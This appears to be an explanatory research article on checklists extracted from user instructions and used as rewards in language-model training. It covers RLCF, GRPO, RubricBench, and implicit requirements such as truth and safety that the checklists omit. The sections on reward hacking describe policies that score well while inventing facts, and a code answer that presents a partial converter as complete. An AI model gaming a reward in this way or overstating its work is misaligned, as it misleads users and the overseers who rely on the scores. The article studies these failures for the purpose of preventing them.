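# Implicit requirements missing from checklists extracted from user instructions

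## How an instruction becomes a checklist and a reward

In language model training, a checklist is a list of yes/no questions that a model derives from a single user instruction. A grader applies these questions to each response, and the share that the response satisfies becomes its reward, the number that training is meant to increase. Checklists are useful because most of what people ask of a language model has no answer key. For example, there is no single correct cover letter to compare a response against, but a program or a second model can check whether a cover letter names the employer and fits on a page.

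A checklist extracted from an instruction records what the user asked for, but users leave a lot out. People who ask for a letter rarely add that its statements should be true or that it should be fit to send. These are implicit requirements, which the user doesn't state but would reject a response for breaking. If the checklist omits them, the reward computed from it doesn't depend on whether the response meets them.

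In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes responses to a batch of prompts. The responses are scored, and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights to make the better ones more likely. Lambert's online book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the core of this update as a product of two terms: the direction in which to move the weights to make a given response more likely, and a number for how good the response was. The weights move in that direction if the number is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. Anyone's idea of quality therefore reaches the model mainly through the score.

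In mathematics and programming, software can easily score a response by comparing the final answer with a known one or running the code against tests. For open-ended requests, developers have often relied on a reward model, a network trained on human preferences that returns one overall number. Checklists are a more recent alternative. They are a type of rubric, which is any list of weighted grading criteria for a prompt, including lists that experts write or that a model derives from a reference answer.

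Suppose a tenant types: "Write a polite email of at most 150 words asking my landlord to repair the heating, and mention my two earlier requests." A checklist for this instruction might have four items of equal weight:

1. Does the email ask for the repair?
2. Does it mention both earlier requests?
3. Is it polite?
4. Is it within 150 words?

### Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) introduced Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback (RLCF), to their knowledge the first use of generated checklists in reinforcement learning. They had a large model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, write checklists for 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots. The model also weighted each item's importance from 0 to 100. The researchers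 compared two extraction methods and used the one that shows the model sample responses as well as the instruction. They added one fixed requirement to every list.

The policy, which was the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the main experiment, then wrote two responses to each instruction. The large model, acting as judge, scored each response from 0 to 100 on every checklist item instead of answering yes or no. A single score is noisy, so the researchers sampled 25 per item and averaged them. Grading took 92 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors, compared with roughly three hours for the training itself. Sampling five scores per item cut grading to 40 hours and kept much of the benefit, although the gains on FollowBench, a test with layered constraints, became less consistent.

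Language models are poor at counting letters or words, so for items about form the pipeline adds a verifier program. A model writes this short Python function only if it is very confident that the function will check the requirement exactly. A pass counts as 100 and a failure as 0, and the researchers average the result with the judge's score. In the landlord email, a program could check the word limit, but only the judge can score politeness. Averaging also guards against programs that check too little. For a request to translate a greeting into Spanish, the program gave 100 to both a correct translation and garbled fragments from several languages, while the judge gave them 95.2 and 0.

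The score of a response is the weighted average of its item scores. The researchers keep only the 40% of response pairs that differ most on at least one item, reasoning that nearly equal responses offer little to learn from. In a side experiment, selecting pairs by their overall score instead made almost no difference when the filter was moderate. Discarding 90% of the pairs sharply reduced performance under either rule.

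The remaining response pairs are used for preference tuning with a method called direct preference optimization. The higher-scoring response in each pair is labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected", and training makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. This step does not use the size of the gap between the two scores.

Trained in this way, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved on all five benchmarks that Viswanathan and colleagues tried, with gains of 4 points on FollowBench (in the rate at which responses met every constraint), 6 points on InFoBench and 3 points in win rate on Arena-Hard. Three of the five measure compliance with constraints stated in the prompt, which is what an extracted checklist records, so gains on them are little evidence that responses got better at meeting unstated requirements. The other two, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, use ordinary user queries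 and compare whole responses. The modest improvement on these two suggests that something beyond literal compliance got better, or at least did not get worse.

### What "if and only if" presupposes

Viswanathan and colleagues define a checklist so that a response is acceptable if and only if the answer to every item is yes. Each item is therefore necessary, so a 170-word email fails on length however well it reads. The items are also jointly sufficient, so an email that passes all four is acceptable. This second condition holds only if the list is complete.

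An email might ask for the repair, stay polite, run to 120 words and refer to the tenant's earlier requests "of 3 and 17 January". If the model made up those dates, sending the email would give the landlord a false record. The email still gets four yeses and is acceptable by the definition, but a tenant who noticed the dates would not send it.

The paper's criteria for checklists are somewhat weaker than its definition requires. Checklists must be comprehensive, meaning that they cover *most* relevant aspects of quality, and natural, meaning that the instruction entails their items. These two criteria are in tension for implicit requirements. Truth is surely a relevant aspect of quality in a letter to a landlord, but it is much less clear that the words of the tenant's instruction entail it.

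One of the checklists printed in the paper has this problem. A user asked how dyspraxia, a disorder of coordination, affects the delivery of incident command in the fire service. The five items are whether the text explains the effect, flows logically, covers multiple ways in which dyspraxia matters, avoids irrelevant information and is concise. The user hadn't asked for logical flow or concision, so extraction can evidently add requirements that the user didn't state, but none of the items covers whether the explanation is correct.

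A judge may read correctness into "explains", and the grading prompt requires a score of 0 for a critical error relevant to the item. But the judge must also "ignore other aspects of response quality not implied by the question". In the prompt's worked example, an unfunny answer scores 100 for factual detail although the user had asked for humor. This is sensible, given that each item is supposed to test one thing, but it means a requirement without its own item counts only as far as the judge finds it implied by another item.

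### From items to one number

RLCF grades each item on a scale. Much other work asks the judge for a bare yes or no and combines the verdicts in a normalized weighted sum, which Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write as

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the response and *k* the number of items; *w<sub>j</sub>* is the weight of item *j*, and *c<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if the judge finds the item satisfied and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight makes rewards comparable between prompts whose lists differ in length or weights. With equal weights, the reward is the fraction of items satisfied, so each item of the landlord checklist is worth 0.25. The rubrics in this study were for medical and science questions, and a model wrote them from reference answers instead of extracting them from instructions, but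 the arithmetic is the same.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this sum the standard choice, and *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) treats summing or averaging as the default. Methods differ mostly in how they handle bad behavior. Gunjal and colleagues word such items as things avoided ("the response avoids misinformation"), so a response earns an item's weight by satisfying it. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, allow negative weights and credit the response when the behavior is absent. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* subtracts the penalty and limits the total to between 0 and 1. Under all of these conventions, a quality that no item mentions effectively has a weight of zero.

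The sum is also less strict than the definition of acceptability, under which a single "no" makes a response unacceptable. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* points out that, with a sum, a response can make up for failing a critical item by satisfying easier ones. A rude email that meets the other three conditions scores 0.75, the same as a courteous one whose only fault is running ten words over the limit.

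### Comparing responses within a group

Viswanathan and colleagues confined themselves to preference tuning and left other kinds of reinforcement learning to future work. The three rubric studies by Gunjal and colleagues, by Mahmoud and colleagues and in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* all train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. For each prompt the policy writes a group of responses; Gunjal and colleagues used 16. The algorithm computes a reward for each and converts it into an advantage, a measure of how much better the response did than the rest of its group:

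$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where *r<sub>i</sub>* is the reward of response *i*, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Take a group of four landlord emails:

| Email | Items satisfied | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets all four conditions | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | +1.41 |
| Mentions only one earlier request | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Runs to 190 words | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0 |
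| Is curt and runs to 190 words | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | −1.41 |

Training makes the first email more likely and the last one less likely. The two in the middle score exactly the group mean, so their reward makes them neither more nor less likely. GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token (a word or word fragment) in a response, so it reinforces everything else in the first email as strongly as the parts that earned the reward.

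Only differences in reward affect the advantages, so adding 0.2 to all four rewards would leave them unchanged. In a group of two with unequal rewards, the advantages are +1 and −1 whether the gap is one item or three. *NGRPO* (2025) notes that when all rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero. If all four emails met all four conditions but two contained invented dates, the reward would not favor the two without them.

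The GRPO objective has one other term, a penalty for moving far from a reference model, usually the policy as it was before this training. The penalty may preserve a quality missing from the checklist if the reference model already had it. But the penalty depends only on distance from that model, regardless of whether a change is for better or worse, and according to Lambert, many recent training setups omit it, especially those for reasoning.

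### Reward hacking

Developers want a good email, and a checklist reward uses the number of satisfied items as a proxy for that. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave what they describe as the first formal definition of reward hacking, which occurs when optimizing an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance according to the true reward.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a reward as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward over the behavior of some base policy. For a checklist, the base policy would be the model before this training. Optimization does harm when it breaks the correlation and leaves the true reward lower than it was at the start. Among the emails that the model writes before training, those that satisfy more of the four items are probably better. That correlation need not hold once training has selected responses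 for satisfying the items.

An incomplete checklist is not necessarily safe to use as a reward, even if every item on it is reasonable, because raising the score on the listed items can lower the true reward. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if increasing the expected proxy reward can never decrease the expected true reward. They found that leaving terms out of a reward function usually does not produce an unhackable proxy. Over the set of all stochastic policies, which choose actions at random with some probabilities, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. This result shows that a harmful change exists somewhere among all possible policies, but it does not predict that a given training run will go wrong.

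In their work on medical and science rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish two reasons a policy can score well without deserving to in rubric-based training. The first, which they call verifier failure, is that the judge credits an item the response does not satisfy, as when it passes a 170-word email as within the limit. A stronger judge or a word-counting program reduces this problem. The second is that the rubric leaves out something that matters, so the judge can be right about every item while the response as a whole is worse. The invented January dates are an example. A better judge would not catch them, because no item on the tenant's list requires the dates to be real.

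## Identifying what the user left unsaid

The invented January dates are an obvious fault once someone has pointed them out, but people who build or audit a checklist have to find such faults in advance, from an instruction that does not mention them. They can test each candidate against the definition of an implicit requirement by asking whether the user would reject a response for failing it.

### The rejection test

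For a single prompt, the test takes four steps:

1. Write down everything the instruction states.
2. Gather responses that satisfy all of it and look for faults. Some should come from real models. Others can be invented, by asking how a response could obey every word and still be no use.
3. For each fault, ask whether this user, knowing of it, would refuse the response or send it back.
4. If so, write the requirement as a condition that a reader could check, and note the reason the user would care.

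The user has to know of the fault because users don't notice many faults on their own. A tenant who believes an invented lease clause is real will send the email that cites it. The user also has to refuse the response, not merely prefer a different one. The tenant might like a warmer closing line but would send the email without it.

Step 2 calls for real responses because people who write prompts tend to overlook requirements that apply only sometimes. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) assembled 60 plausible requirements for giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining code. They took 35% from published prompts, 23.3% from a model's brainstorming about what could go wrong, and 41.7% from a model's analysis of faults in the output of smaller models. Two in five requirements were conditional, such as mentioning visas, which matters only for trips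 abroad, but only 14.3% of those from published prompts were.

### Correctness, helpfulness, safety and coherence

Most of what the test finds falls into one of four categories. These overlap, but in an audit, finding a fault matters more than choosing its category.

A response is correct if what it asserts is true, or at least supported by what the user supplied. The landlord email fails if it cites "clause 14 of our lease" as requiring repairs within seven days when the user never supplied the lease. Correctness is harder to judge when the falsehood comes from the user. Suppose the tenant asks for the email to say that the law gives landlords 24 hours to restore heating, but no such law applies. Leaving the claim out would disobey the instruction, while repeating it could embarrass the tenant. The tenant would probably want to know about the error, so the implicit requirement is to point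 it out.

A helpful response serves the purpose behind the request. The tenant wants a warm home, and two earlier requests have evidently not produced one. A third request that asks for the repair "when convenient" and doesn't clearly ask for a date is easy to put off again. Some tenants would send it anyway, so this is a less certain failure than the invented clause. Yang and colleagues give an example in which the user is unlikely to notice the omission. Someone asks for a seven-day itinerary for China in July, and the answer does not mention entry requirements. A traveler without the right visa cannot use even an excellent itinerary. Whether the omission matters depends on the traveler's passport, which the prompt does not mention.

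A response is safe if using it does not expose anyone to serious harm. Below the email, the model might add a tip to run an outdoor gas heater in the bedroom until the repair, which could fill the room with carbon monoxide. The tenant would certainly reject that advice on learning of the danger. But the rejection test works less well when the harm falls on someone else. A tenant who asks for a letter threatening the landlord's family will not reject it for being threatening. A developer has good reason to forbid such a letter, but that rule has to be added to the list separately because it can't be inferred from what the user wants.

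Coherence means that the parts fit together into one finished thing of the kind the user asked for. An outline ("greeting, heating problem, two earlier requests, polite thanks") is not an email. The instruction says "email", but each of the four checklist items presupposes one, so none tests for it. Contradictions are harder to catch. An email could ask for the repair by Friday and end by saying there is no hurry. A judge that checks one item at a time would still pass it, because it contains a request, mentions the earlier messages, is polite and has an acceptable length.

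### Where the requirement comes from

The four headings describe what goes wrong, but knowing where a missing requirement comes from is more useful for choosing a fix. Some requirements follow from the context of the specific prompt, some apply to nearly any response, and some depend on personal preferences or facts that nobody could infer.

| Source | In the landlord email | Repair |
|---|---|---|
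| Context of this prompt | It asks for a date, because two requests have already failed | Better extraction, giving an item for this prompt |
| Standing requirement | It contains no invented facts | A default item on every checklist, or a holistic score |
| Personal preference or private fact | It does not invite the landlord to check the rent account, because the tenant is behind | Ask the user, or leave it off |

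An inferable requirement needs its own item, since a general item such as "Is the response helpful?" would leave the judge to work out the date problem again for every response. The extracting model needs the context, and it also helps to provide flawed responses, as the preferred extraction method in Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback did with sample responses. Another option is to complete the instruction before extracting the checklist. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites work by Sarkar and colleagues in which a system that rewrote instructions to account for what they left out got better responses from the model. Extracting checklists from rewritten instructions would still need its own test.

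Standing requirements are the same for every prompt, so the builder can write them once instead of relying on a model to infer them 130,000 times. Neither approach helps with personal preferences. If the checklist includes a guess about the tenant's favorite sign-off, it lowers the reward of emails that the tenant would gladly have sent.

Researchers often use "implicit" constraints in a narrower sense. *ImpRIF* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) studies instructions in which the model must infer some constraints through knowledge, logic or arithmetic. One prompt requires the number of sentences to differ by at most one from the number of Jupiter's Galilean moons. There are four, so the reply must have three to five sentences. The paper represents each constraint as a graph of reasoning steps and pairs it with a program that checks the result.

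These puzzles are difficult for models. On the study's own test set, Qwen3-32B satisfied every constraint for 21.4% of instructions before training and 57.6% afterwards. But the user did state these constraints, though indirectly, and each has one right answer that follows from the text. The moons prompt also asks how to speed up real-time tasks in an embedded system, and none of its three listed requirements concerns whether the advice is sound. An extractor could therefore become very good at *ImpRIF*'s kind of inference and still omit the requirements that a response be true and safe.

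### Why people leave requirements out

A user who does not ask for true statements has usually not forgotten to. The philosopher Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, argued that people normally treat conversation as a cooperative effort with a purpose that both sides recognize. His cooperative principle tells each participant to contribute what that purpose requires at that stage. Under it he placed four groups of maxims:

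- Quantity: be as informative as the exchange requires, and no more so.
- Quality: try to say what is true. Do not say what you believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid ambiguity.

People rarely ask each other to follow the maxims because they already expect it. Grice extends the point from talk to practical help, which is closer to what a user wants from a language model. If he needs sugar for a cake that someone is helping him make, he does not expect to be handed salt, and he would not think to rule it out when asking.

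Grice's maxims match the kinds of requirement fairly well, except for safety. The lease clause breaks the maxim of Quality because the model had no evidence for it, even if the lease happens to contain such a clause. The email with no request for a date breaks the maxim of Quantity because it says less than its purpose requires, and the outline and the contradictory email break the maxim of Manner. Safety presumably belongs with the aesthetic, social and moral maxims, such as "Be polite", which Grice mentions but sets aside as less closely tied to the purposes of talk. The tenant asked for politeness, so users evidently state some requirements they could have taken for granted, and their silence about the rest is not a sign of indifference.

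Grice also says that to work out an unstated meaning, a hearer needs the words, the cooperative principle, the context, background knowledge, and the assumption that both parties share all of this. An extractor has the words and a great deal of general knowledge but often lacks the context, such as whether the tenant has a written lease. People constantly infer unstated meanings and are mostly unaware of doing so, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*. This helps explain why users cannot simply list their unstated requirements when asked.

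Software engineers faced the same problem long before language models. In requirements engineering, the work of finding out what a system must do, tacit knowledge is what the customer knows but does not tell the analyst. Gervasi, Gacitua and colleagues (2013) point out in *Unpacking tacit knowledge for requirements engineering* that tacit knowledge spares people from making everything "tediously and painstakingly explicit", provided that they share an understanding of what goes unsaid. Without that understanding, the software may not meet the customer's requirements.

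*Unknown knowns*, a summary of a panel discussion in the same field, lists four reasons a customer may not share knowledge: they withhold it deliberately, don't realize it is valuable, can't put it into words, or don't know they have it. The tenant who hides the unpaid rent withholds it deliberately, and Grice's maxims would not lead anyone to guess that the rent is unpaid. Grice's account is strongest for standing requirements, which everyone shares, and weakest for private facts.

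### How models handle underspecified prompts

An incomplete checklist would matter less if models reliably met the requirements that users leave out. Yang and colleagues measured how often models do this. For each of three tasks, they used 20 requirements and wrote prompts that each stated ten of them, rotating the selection so that every requirement was stated equally often. They checked the responses against all 20, using a short program or a language model as judge. On a sample they checked by hand, the language model judges agreed with people 95.6% of the time.

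Leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered the rate at which GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and o3-mini met it by 22.6% on average, and by as much as 93.1%. Yet in 41.1% of cases a model met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time, which the researchers call guessing the requirement. Models guessed 70.7% of format requirements but only 22.9% of conditional ones. Someone must infer most conditional requirements from the particular prompt, so a builder should not count on the model to supply them.

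A model can also stop meeting requirements it used to meet by default. When the researchers compared successive versions of the same model, compliance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. Between two releases of GPT-4o about three months apart, responses became 48% less likely to be easy to skim when the prompt did not ask for skimmable text. Reinforcement learning also changes a model, and although the study did not test it, the results are a reason not to assume that good defaults will survive training.

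Asking users to write down every requirement is not much of a solution. Models followed a single stated requirement 98.7% of the time, but with 19 in the prompt the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama. This drop comes from requirements that the responding model has to handle together as it writes, so a longer checklist that only the judge reads would not necessarily have the same effect.

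The prompts behind these results imitate those of developers, who need an application to behave well over many conversations. Yang and colleagues consider the problem less serious for a person who needs one good answer, but someone building a checklist reward is closer to the developer's position, since the reward has to work over many responses. The models tested are also old, and o3-mini guessed about a fifth more of the requirements than Llama did, so current models may well guess more.

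A more important limit is that the researchers told the model that proposed requirements to avoid universal ones. Their prompt gives "helpful and harmless" as an example of a bad requirement because it is too general. A few universal requirements got through anyway, such as accurate numbers in product descriptions, but the study mostly measures requirements specific to a task. It therefore provides little evidence about how often models are truthful or safe without being told.

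### When a default does not apply

Suppose the tenant asks for a satirical press release in which the landlord unveils "heritage-temperature living". Nearly every sentence in it should be false, so a checklist item requiring true statements would reward the dullest version.

Grice observes that a speaker can cancel an unstated implication, either explicitly, by adding a clause, or through a context that makes the exception clear. A user can cancel the unstated requirements of a prompt in the same two ways. "Include five spelling mistakes for my students to find" explicitly cancels the requirement of correct spelling, while the word "satirical" cancels the requirement of literal truth because people know that satire need not be literally true.

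A request for satire, fiction or deliberate errors usually removes only part of the requirement to be accurate. Grice's example of irony is a man who says "X is a fine friend" about someone who has just betrayed him. The words are false, but the listener understands that he is making a true point. Satire works in a similar way, so a satirical press release fails if readers might take it for a real announcement. In a spelling exercise with five deliberate mistakes, a sixth, accidental one is still a fault, and the answer key must be correct. A short story can invent a town and its history, but a character who dies in chapter two should not reappear in chapter five without explanation. The safety requirement also still applies in fiction, including when a character recites instructions for a poison that would work.

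The rejection test handles these cases because it is applied to a specific user and prompt. The user who wanted satire would not reject the press release for being untrue. A fixed default item cannot adapt in this way unless its wording allows exceptions. For requirements that apply only sometimes, Yang and colleagues had their judge first decide whether the requirement applies to the input, and count it as met if it does not. The result then depends on whether the judge recognizes the exception, which can be hard with satire.

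### Whose requirement is it?

In an automated pipeline, a language model has to predict the user's reaction, and it may attribute its own preferences to the user. The checklist for the dyspraxia question, described earlier, required a concise answer even though the user had not asked for one. That requirement may reflect what the user wanted, or only the extracting model's preference for short answers.

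Human analysts make the same kind of mistake. Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi (2016), in *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, studied 34 simulated interviews in which customers described software they wanted. In their model, the analyst interprets what the customer says, then checks whether the interpretation fits their picture of the problem so far. If a wrong interpretation fits, the analyst accepts it without noticing the error. The researchers present this as a framework drawn from their own interviews, not as a rigorous experiment, but it describes well how a judge that cannot question the user could be confident and mistaken.

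People with relevant knowledge also disagree. When Yang and colleagues asked three annotators per task to pick the most important requirements, their choices differed, and the researchers kept every requirement that at least one annotator had picked. They regard the differences as natural because people have different priorities. Keeping every pick is reasonable when the goal is variety, but a checklist made this way would impose one person's priority on every user.

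The best reply to the objection draws on Grice's account of conversational implicature, his term for meaning that a hearer works out from the cooperative principle. A hearer may grasp an implicature by intuition, but it counts as one only if an argument could replace the intuition. A builder can hold implicit requirements to the same standard, which is why they note a reason in step 4. For the lease clause, the argument is that the tenant will send this email to someone who has a copy of the lease, and a false citation will damage the tenant's case. No similar argument supports a warmer closing line. For concision in the dyspraxia answer, the argument would have to come from something in the conversation, such as a request for a summary.

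Having several people apply the test independently provides a further check, and a requirement that only one of them proposes is probably a preference. Using several language models is a weaker check because they may share the same tastes. If the user is available, asking them is better than either. Ferrari and colleagues found that when the analyst openly raised an ambiguity, the customer often disclosed knowledge that would otherwise have stayed hidden. This isn't possible when training on logged conversations, because the users are no longer there to ask.

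The objection is therefore strongest against requirements like the request for a date, where the case for inclusion is decent but a sensible tenant might disagree. Whoever builds the checklist could give such items a low weight or drop them. The objection is much weaker against the ban on invented facts, because leaving that out to avoid imposing a taste would give truth a weight of zero, which hardly any tenant would choose.

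## How much an extracted checklist leaves out

Applying the rejection test by hand is impractical for a large training set, so builders leave this to an extractor, the language model that writes the checklists. The requirements it omits depend largely on what builders tell it to look for and the input they give it.

### What builders tell the extractor

In *IFDECORATOR*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) had language models split 21,000 instructions into a task description, constraints and input. The models then sorted the constraints into hard ones, which software can verify, and soft ones, which call for judgment, and wrote checklists for the instructions that contained soft constraints. Nothing in the procedure directs the models to look for requirements that the user did not state.

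Checking only the constraints in a request can miss its main purpose. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a user asks for a blog post title inside double angle brackets, and a program checks for the brackets. A model can pass by returning just the word "title" inside them. To address this, Guo and colleagues added a separate check of whether the response fulfills the user's intent. They also removed mathematics, code and reasoning tasks from their data because their verifier had no reference answers for judging them. This excludes the prompts on which errors are most obvious, but a false statement can still ruin a response to an ordinary request, such as one for an email.

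Other builders ask for an exhaustive list. In *RubricBench*, a benchmark for model-written grading criteria, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) print the prompt they used for a method called OpenRubric. The model must isolate every constraint, including implicit ones, which the prompt describes as implied tasks such as answering all sub-questions. The prompt includes a sample instruction to write five concise bullet points on the benefits of hydration, in a professional tone and without brand names. The nine items in the sample checklist cover six requirements, three of them twice: the number of points, bullet format, brands, topic, concision and tone. The user stated all six. No item covers whether the benefits are real, so five bullet points claiming that water cures infections could get full marks. An extractor that imitates this sample will write long checklists that still omit factual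 accuracy.

*ACE-RL* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trains models to write long documents. It explicitly asks a large model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, to identify both the requirements a user states and those the user expects but doesn't state. Over 32,000 instructions, the checklists averaged 5.48 items, counting both kinds.

One of their examples shows how mixed the results can be. A user lists some disks and asks for a storage layout, giving redundancy, space and cost as priorities and adding that performance is not the main consideration. The first implicit item is whether the layout uses the space well while allowing for expansion or spare disks, which the user may well care about. The second is whether it isolates slower disks to protect performance and reliability, although the user has just said performance matters less. Neither item covers whether the layout's capacity figures are right,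 though someone who bought hardware based on a wrong figure would surely reject the answer.

Chen, Sun and colleagues name logical flow, depth of analysis and completeness as implicit expectations when they explain their method, but not truth or safety. Training on these checklists raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 57.0 to 78.6 on WritingBench, a test of long-form writing. The researchers compared this result with fine-tuning and with training on a judge's general score, but not with training on checklists that lacked the implicit items, so the gain does not show what those items contributed.

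### Showing the extractor some responses

An extractor given only the instruction tends to repeat it. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, the study that introduced RLCF, calls this the direct method and compares it with a candidate-based one. In the candidate-based method, four models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters first answer the instruction, so the answers vary in quality. The extractor then uses these answers to write a checklist of all the ways a response could fail. This resembles the second step of the rejection test, except that a model looks for the faults.

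Viswanathan and colleagues compared the two methods on InFoBench instructions. They graded the checklists for 50 of the easier instructions by hand and had GPT-4o grade those for all 500.

| Measure | Direct | Candidate-based |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, by hand | 74.0 | 82.0 |
| Comprehensiveness, by GPT-4o | 69.2 | 64.8 |
| Preferred overall, by hand | 38.0% | 56.0% |
| Preferred overall, by GPT-4o | 40.6% | 51.2% |

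The two evaluations give the same result for overall preference but opposite results for comprehensiveness, the measure closest to coverage, although the paper describes them as pointing in the same direction. If the hand scores are percentages of the 50 checklists, they differ by only four checklists, which could easily be chance. GPT-4o graded ten times as many, but a model that misses a requirement when writing a checklist may also miss it when grading one. It remains unclear whether checklists written after seeing responses are more complete.

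Either result is plausible. Weak models make conspicuous mistakes, and each one can lead the extractor to add an item that the instruction alone would not suggest. But the samples don't reveal a requirement that all of them meet, or one whose violation the extractor can't detect, such as an invented lease clause that looks much like a real one.

The candidate-based checklists produced better models. On FollowBench, the share of responses meeting every constraint rose from 71.4% before training to 72.8% with direct checklists and 75.3% with candidate-based ones. On IFEval, which tests constraints that software can check, the direct checklists lowered the average slightly, from 77.3 to 76.9, while the candidate-based ones raised it to 78.6. The two methods were about equal on InFoBench. The paper suggests that candidate-based checklists worked better because they are more detailed and objective,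 or because they give an already well-trained model more information than the prompt does. All three benchmarks test stated constraints, so these results don't show whether the checklists captured more of what users leave out.

### Comparing extracted checklists with human ones

RubricBench measures this more directly. It contains 1,147 pairs of responses, each with an instruction and a record of which response people preferred. Zhang and colleagues took the pairs from existing collections and kept difficult ones, such as those where the worse response is much longer, is better formatted or sounds more confident.

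For RubricBench, expert annotators wrote two to ten yes/no questions for each instruction without seeing either response. Two annotators worked independently, and a senior reviewer merged their lists, keeping only what the two agreed on. The annotators included unstated requirements, such as rest breaks and accessible routes on a walking tour for elderly people. The paper calls these lists rubrics, but they are checklists because the annotators derived them from the instruction alone. This makes RubricBench more relevant to extraction than studies of medical and science rubrics are.

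The researchers then had seven language models choose the better response with no checklist, with a checklist the model wrote itself, and with the human one. GPT-5.1 chose correctly 51.5% of the time with no checklist, 54.6% with its own and 82.9% with the human one. DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 38.8%, 57.8% and 84.9%. Across the seven models, replacing their own checklists with human ones added between 22.1 and 28.3 percentage points. Guessing would score 50%, and some models did worse because the benchmark favors pairs in which the worse response looks better. The gain on ordinary prompts could be much smaller.

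When two people judged 100 of the pairs, they chose correctly 92% of the time with human checklists but only 61% with checklists written by Gemini, so weak judging does not explain the gap. However, the gap does not measure omission alone, because bad items in a checklist can also lead to wrong choices. Zhang and colleagues therefore also counted how many of the human items each extraction method recovered.

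| Method | Items per prompt | Human items recovered | Extracted items matching no human item |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |

CheckEval, the best method, missed almost half of the items on the human checklists, even though its own checklists were far longer. Most of the human checklists had four to six items. According to the paper, CheckEval probably did best because it starts from broad criteria that people chose. OpenRubric, which prompts for every constraint, recovered fewer than half of the human items.

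These figures probably make the extractors look somewhat worse than they are, because the matching rule was strict. A model counted an extracted item as a match only if it would accept and reject essentially the same responses as the human item. A general question such as "Is the explanation good?" does not match one about a specific concept, although a capable judge might check for that concept when answering it. When people checked 200 of the model's matching decisions, they agreed with 79%. The counts combine stated and unstated requirements, so they do not show how much of what is missing was implicit.

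The paper calls the unmatched items hallucinations. That is too harsh, because some may be reasonable requirements that the annotators left out. The researchers also had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how necessary each item was to the user's intent. It gave the lowest rating, for irrelevant or invented requirements, to 17.9% of model-written items and 10.1% of human-written ones. The average ratings were close, at 3.68 out of 5 for model-written items and 3.83 for human-written ones.

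Some omissions lead a judge to prefer the worse response. In one example, a user asks for Java code that converts database queries from SQL to the MongoDB format and handles all cases, which no program of reasonable size can do. The human-written checklist requires the response to admit this, define which queries it supports and provide code for those. The model-written checklist copies "all cases" as a condition to satisfy, and adds a particular code library and design pattern that the user never mentioned. A judge using it prefers a partial converter presented as complete over a response that states its limits.

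### Whether more computation closes the gap

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubric research, cites RubricBench for the claim that using more computation when the models run cannot close this gap. That claim is stronger than the experiments support. The survey also puts the average gain from human checklists at 27%, which is nearly right, since the seven judges' gains average about 26 percentage points.

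Zhang and colleagues tried two ways of using more computation to extract checklists, and neither helped. Increasing the number of checklists sampled per prompt from 4 to 32 lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 48.0% to 46.8%, while Gemini-3-Flash's stayed between 56.7% and 57.5%. Having the model revise its checklist repeatedly took GPT-4o-mini from 46.7% to 45.7% and Gemini-3-Flash from 58.0% to 58.2%. The paper gives figures for only these two models, both of which are relatively light. Zhang and colleagues did not test other uses of computation, such as letting the extractor look up facts or study sample responses.

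A stronger model may not solve the problem either. Of the seven judges, Gemini-3-Pro was the most accurate without a checklist. Its own checklists raised its accuracy by only 3.1 points, and human ones added another 22.1. Models released since may do better, but a builder would have to test them.

In the same experiments, Gemini-3-Flash reached 58.0% accuracy with its own full checklist, 75.4% with only two randomly chosen human items per prompt, and 85.3% with eight. A few good items evidently help more than a long extracted list, and leaving good items out lowers accuracy.

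A poor checklist can be worse than none. Chen, Han and colleagues cite work by Shen and colleagues in which rubrics generated by a simple method reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6% to 42.9% on JudgeBench, another test of choosing between responses. In RubricBench, though, every judge did at least slightly better with its own checklist than without one.

### Where the loss is largest

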